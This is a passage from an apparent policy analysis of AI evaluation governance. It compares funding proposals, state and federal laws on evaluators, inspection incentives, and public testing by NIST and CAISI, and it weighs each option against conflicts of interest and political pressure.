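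Other proposals would have different organizations run the fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* calls for a new institution to accredit and fund evaluators. It overstates the problem by saying that AI safety claims rest "entirely" on tests by developers or vendors they select, because Cisco and the US government have both tested models without a developer selecting them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would have the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, start the fund with its founding members' money.

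The industry's fund could begin sooner because it wouldn't need a new law, but companies could presumably stop contributing. The Frontier Model Forum supports outside assessment only "where appropriate" and holds that developers decide when to use assessors and how deeply. A fund on those terms would leave developers much of the control that Kalkar and colleagues want to take away.

None of these funds would replace a leaderboard. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, the public would get a short statement of the result and its limits, while the company and its overseers would see the full report. Each result would cover only one version of a system in one kind of use, so a buyer comparing ten models would still have to look at Arena or Artificial Analysis.

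*Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* comes closer to covering commercial benchmarks. It proposes that independent organisations produce all the benchmark scores that developers report when they release a model. These organisations would not depend on any single funder, and developers would have no seats on their boards. Developers could also give their private tests to outsiders to run on many companies' models. Buyers could then compare scores produced by the same procedure instead of by each developer's own version of it.

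Separating who pays for an evaluation from who chooses the evaluator would appeal mainly to people who want outside rules. Defenders of the market would expect the bidding and committees to delay results. People who doubt that evaluations have much influence would probably like the focus on a particular use, but they would want evidence that the results change decisions before requiring anyone to pay for them.

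### Regulating the evaluators

A government could instead leave the market in place and set rules for the companies that work in it. LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits, and that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls. Kalkar and colleagues describe several American laws and a federal bill, none of which clearly covers a public leaderboard:

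| Law or bill | What it does | Would it cover a leaderboard? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Lets evaluators apply for an official designation | Only if the operator applies |
| California AB 1405 | Makes AI auditors register with the state by 2029 | Only if the operator counts as an auditor |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Sets up a trial in which up to five approved evaluators assess AI systems | Only if the state approves the operator, and then only for its assessments |
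| Illinois SB 315 | Requires yearly independent audits of large developers from 2028 | No, it covers audits of catastrophic risks |
| FRONTIER AI Act, as introduced in July 2026 | Would require licensed evaluators to assess very large developers every six months | No, it covers assessments of catastrophic risks |

European officials have concentrated on people who test models with "systemic risk", which is a narrower subject than commercial rankings. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about these testers' qualifications and independence.

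Official approval does little good by itself. The credit-rating agencies had government designation before the 2008 crisis, which probably made investors trust them more. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the oversight body to keep inspecting evaluators' work. It would review a random sample of jobs, plus the most important ones and those that prompted credible complaints, and withdraw the designation of evaluators that repeatedly fell short.

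How well inspection deters cheating depends on what an evaluator has to lose. Suppose inspectors re-examine 20% of jobs and always notice a skewed result. An evaluator that could earn $2 million in extra fees by cheating would do better to be honest only if exposure would cost it more than $10 million, since 20% of $10 million is $2 million. A large firm easily has that much to lose, but a start-up worth $5 million doesn't, so inspectors would have to check more than 40% of its jobs, or the regulator would have to reduce the temptation another way.

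Some of the new rules may increase the temptation towards leniency. In Connecticut, companies that pass verification can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which makes a lenient evaluator more valuable to them. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, would protect evaluators from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. Some protection is reasonable, because a developer could otherwise threaten to sue over every bad result, but the bill would also reduce what a careless evaluator stands to lose. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people", and these provisions might have that effect.

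Lawmakers could write a rule specifically for rankings that requires leaderboards to disclose which developers pay them, or that bars a company from presenting a ranking as independent if it owns one of the products on it. In the United States, a rule requiring rankings to be licensed would probably face a free-speech challenge, since courts have treated Gartner's placements as opinion.

Voluntary designation would suit defenders of the market, because a good evaluator could advertise its designation and others could operate without one. Scholars who want outside rules would be satisfied only if inspections were frequent and penalties serious. People who think rankings rarely change a decision would see little reason to regulate them.

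### Public evaluation

A government laboratory doesn't have to please customers or sell guardrails. In July 2026 NIST launched a public testing programme that gives every model the same data and keeps that data out of training sets. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026), developers submit their models, testing begins with three tasks, and NIST will publish the results. The programme addresses inconsistent methods and developers training on the test. It could still have the same problem with private testing as Arena if a developer may enter many versions.

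NIST also wants to help people who read evaluations. In August it asked for comments on a draft framework for testing AI. It particularly wanted to hear from business decision-makers and procurement specialists, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

Governments are also working together on methods. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives guidance to third-party evaluators. Ten members of the network, including the European Union, support it. The guidance does not cover red-teaming or tests of agents, although attack success rates are among the hardest results for a buyer to interpret.

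Congress may give the government a much larger role in evaluating AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) described three major proposals, none of which had become law as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The three are a revised FRONTIER Act; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer released an advanced model; and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The bills concern dangerous models, so they wouldn't help a law firm choose among safe models for drafting contracts.

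Commercial evaluators can reasonably argue that they are faster, since Promptfoo tested DeepSeek's R1 months before the government did. Official checks on a fixed schedule could also fall behind new releases. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, who think evaluators should reassess each updated version. If evaluators did so only every six months, as the original FRONTIER bill required, about two out of three releases would wait for the next round. A government could instead test important releases as they appear and leave minor ones to commercial evaluators.

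The argument about cost is less convincing. Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI* announced an agreement to test models for the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, and argued that an in-house government laboratory would be costly, slow to build and unlikely to meet demand. That may be true, but Scale was selling the alternative. The agreement also let developers choose whether to share their results with the government, so they could keep bad results private. Meta has since bought part of Scale, which shows how quickly an independent evaluator can acquire a conflict of interest.

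Political pressure is the most serious objection. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute CAISI and described it as "pro-innovation". CAISI says its work with other governments aims to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Staff with those aims might find it easier to publish bad results for a Chinese model than for an American one, though CAISI's findings on DeepSeek agreed with much of what security companies had reported. Official results also carry unusual authority. Abdu and Jacobs, in a law-journal article, observe that policymakers cite evaluations as if they were standards, which experts normally set through deliberation and consensus.

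Political bias would be easier to detect if several governments each ran the same test themselves. But Adan and colleagues found that in all three of the international network's published joint exercises, the institutes that led the work also ran the models, so ten members' names on a report don't amount to ten separate checks. A better arrangement would let an institute in another country repeat a sample of the tests on its own computers and publish the result even if it embarrassed the lead institute.

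Scholars who want outside rules would welcome public evaluation if the laboratory's budget and leadership were protected from ministers who disliked its findings. Defenders of the market could accept it as an addition to commercial testing, but not as a replacement. People who doubt that general scores matter would probably prefer to spend the money helping agencies test models on their own work, as the General Services Administration has begun to do with CAISI.
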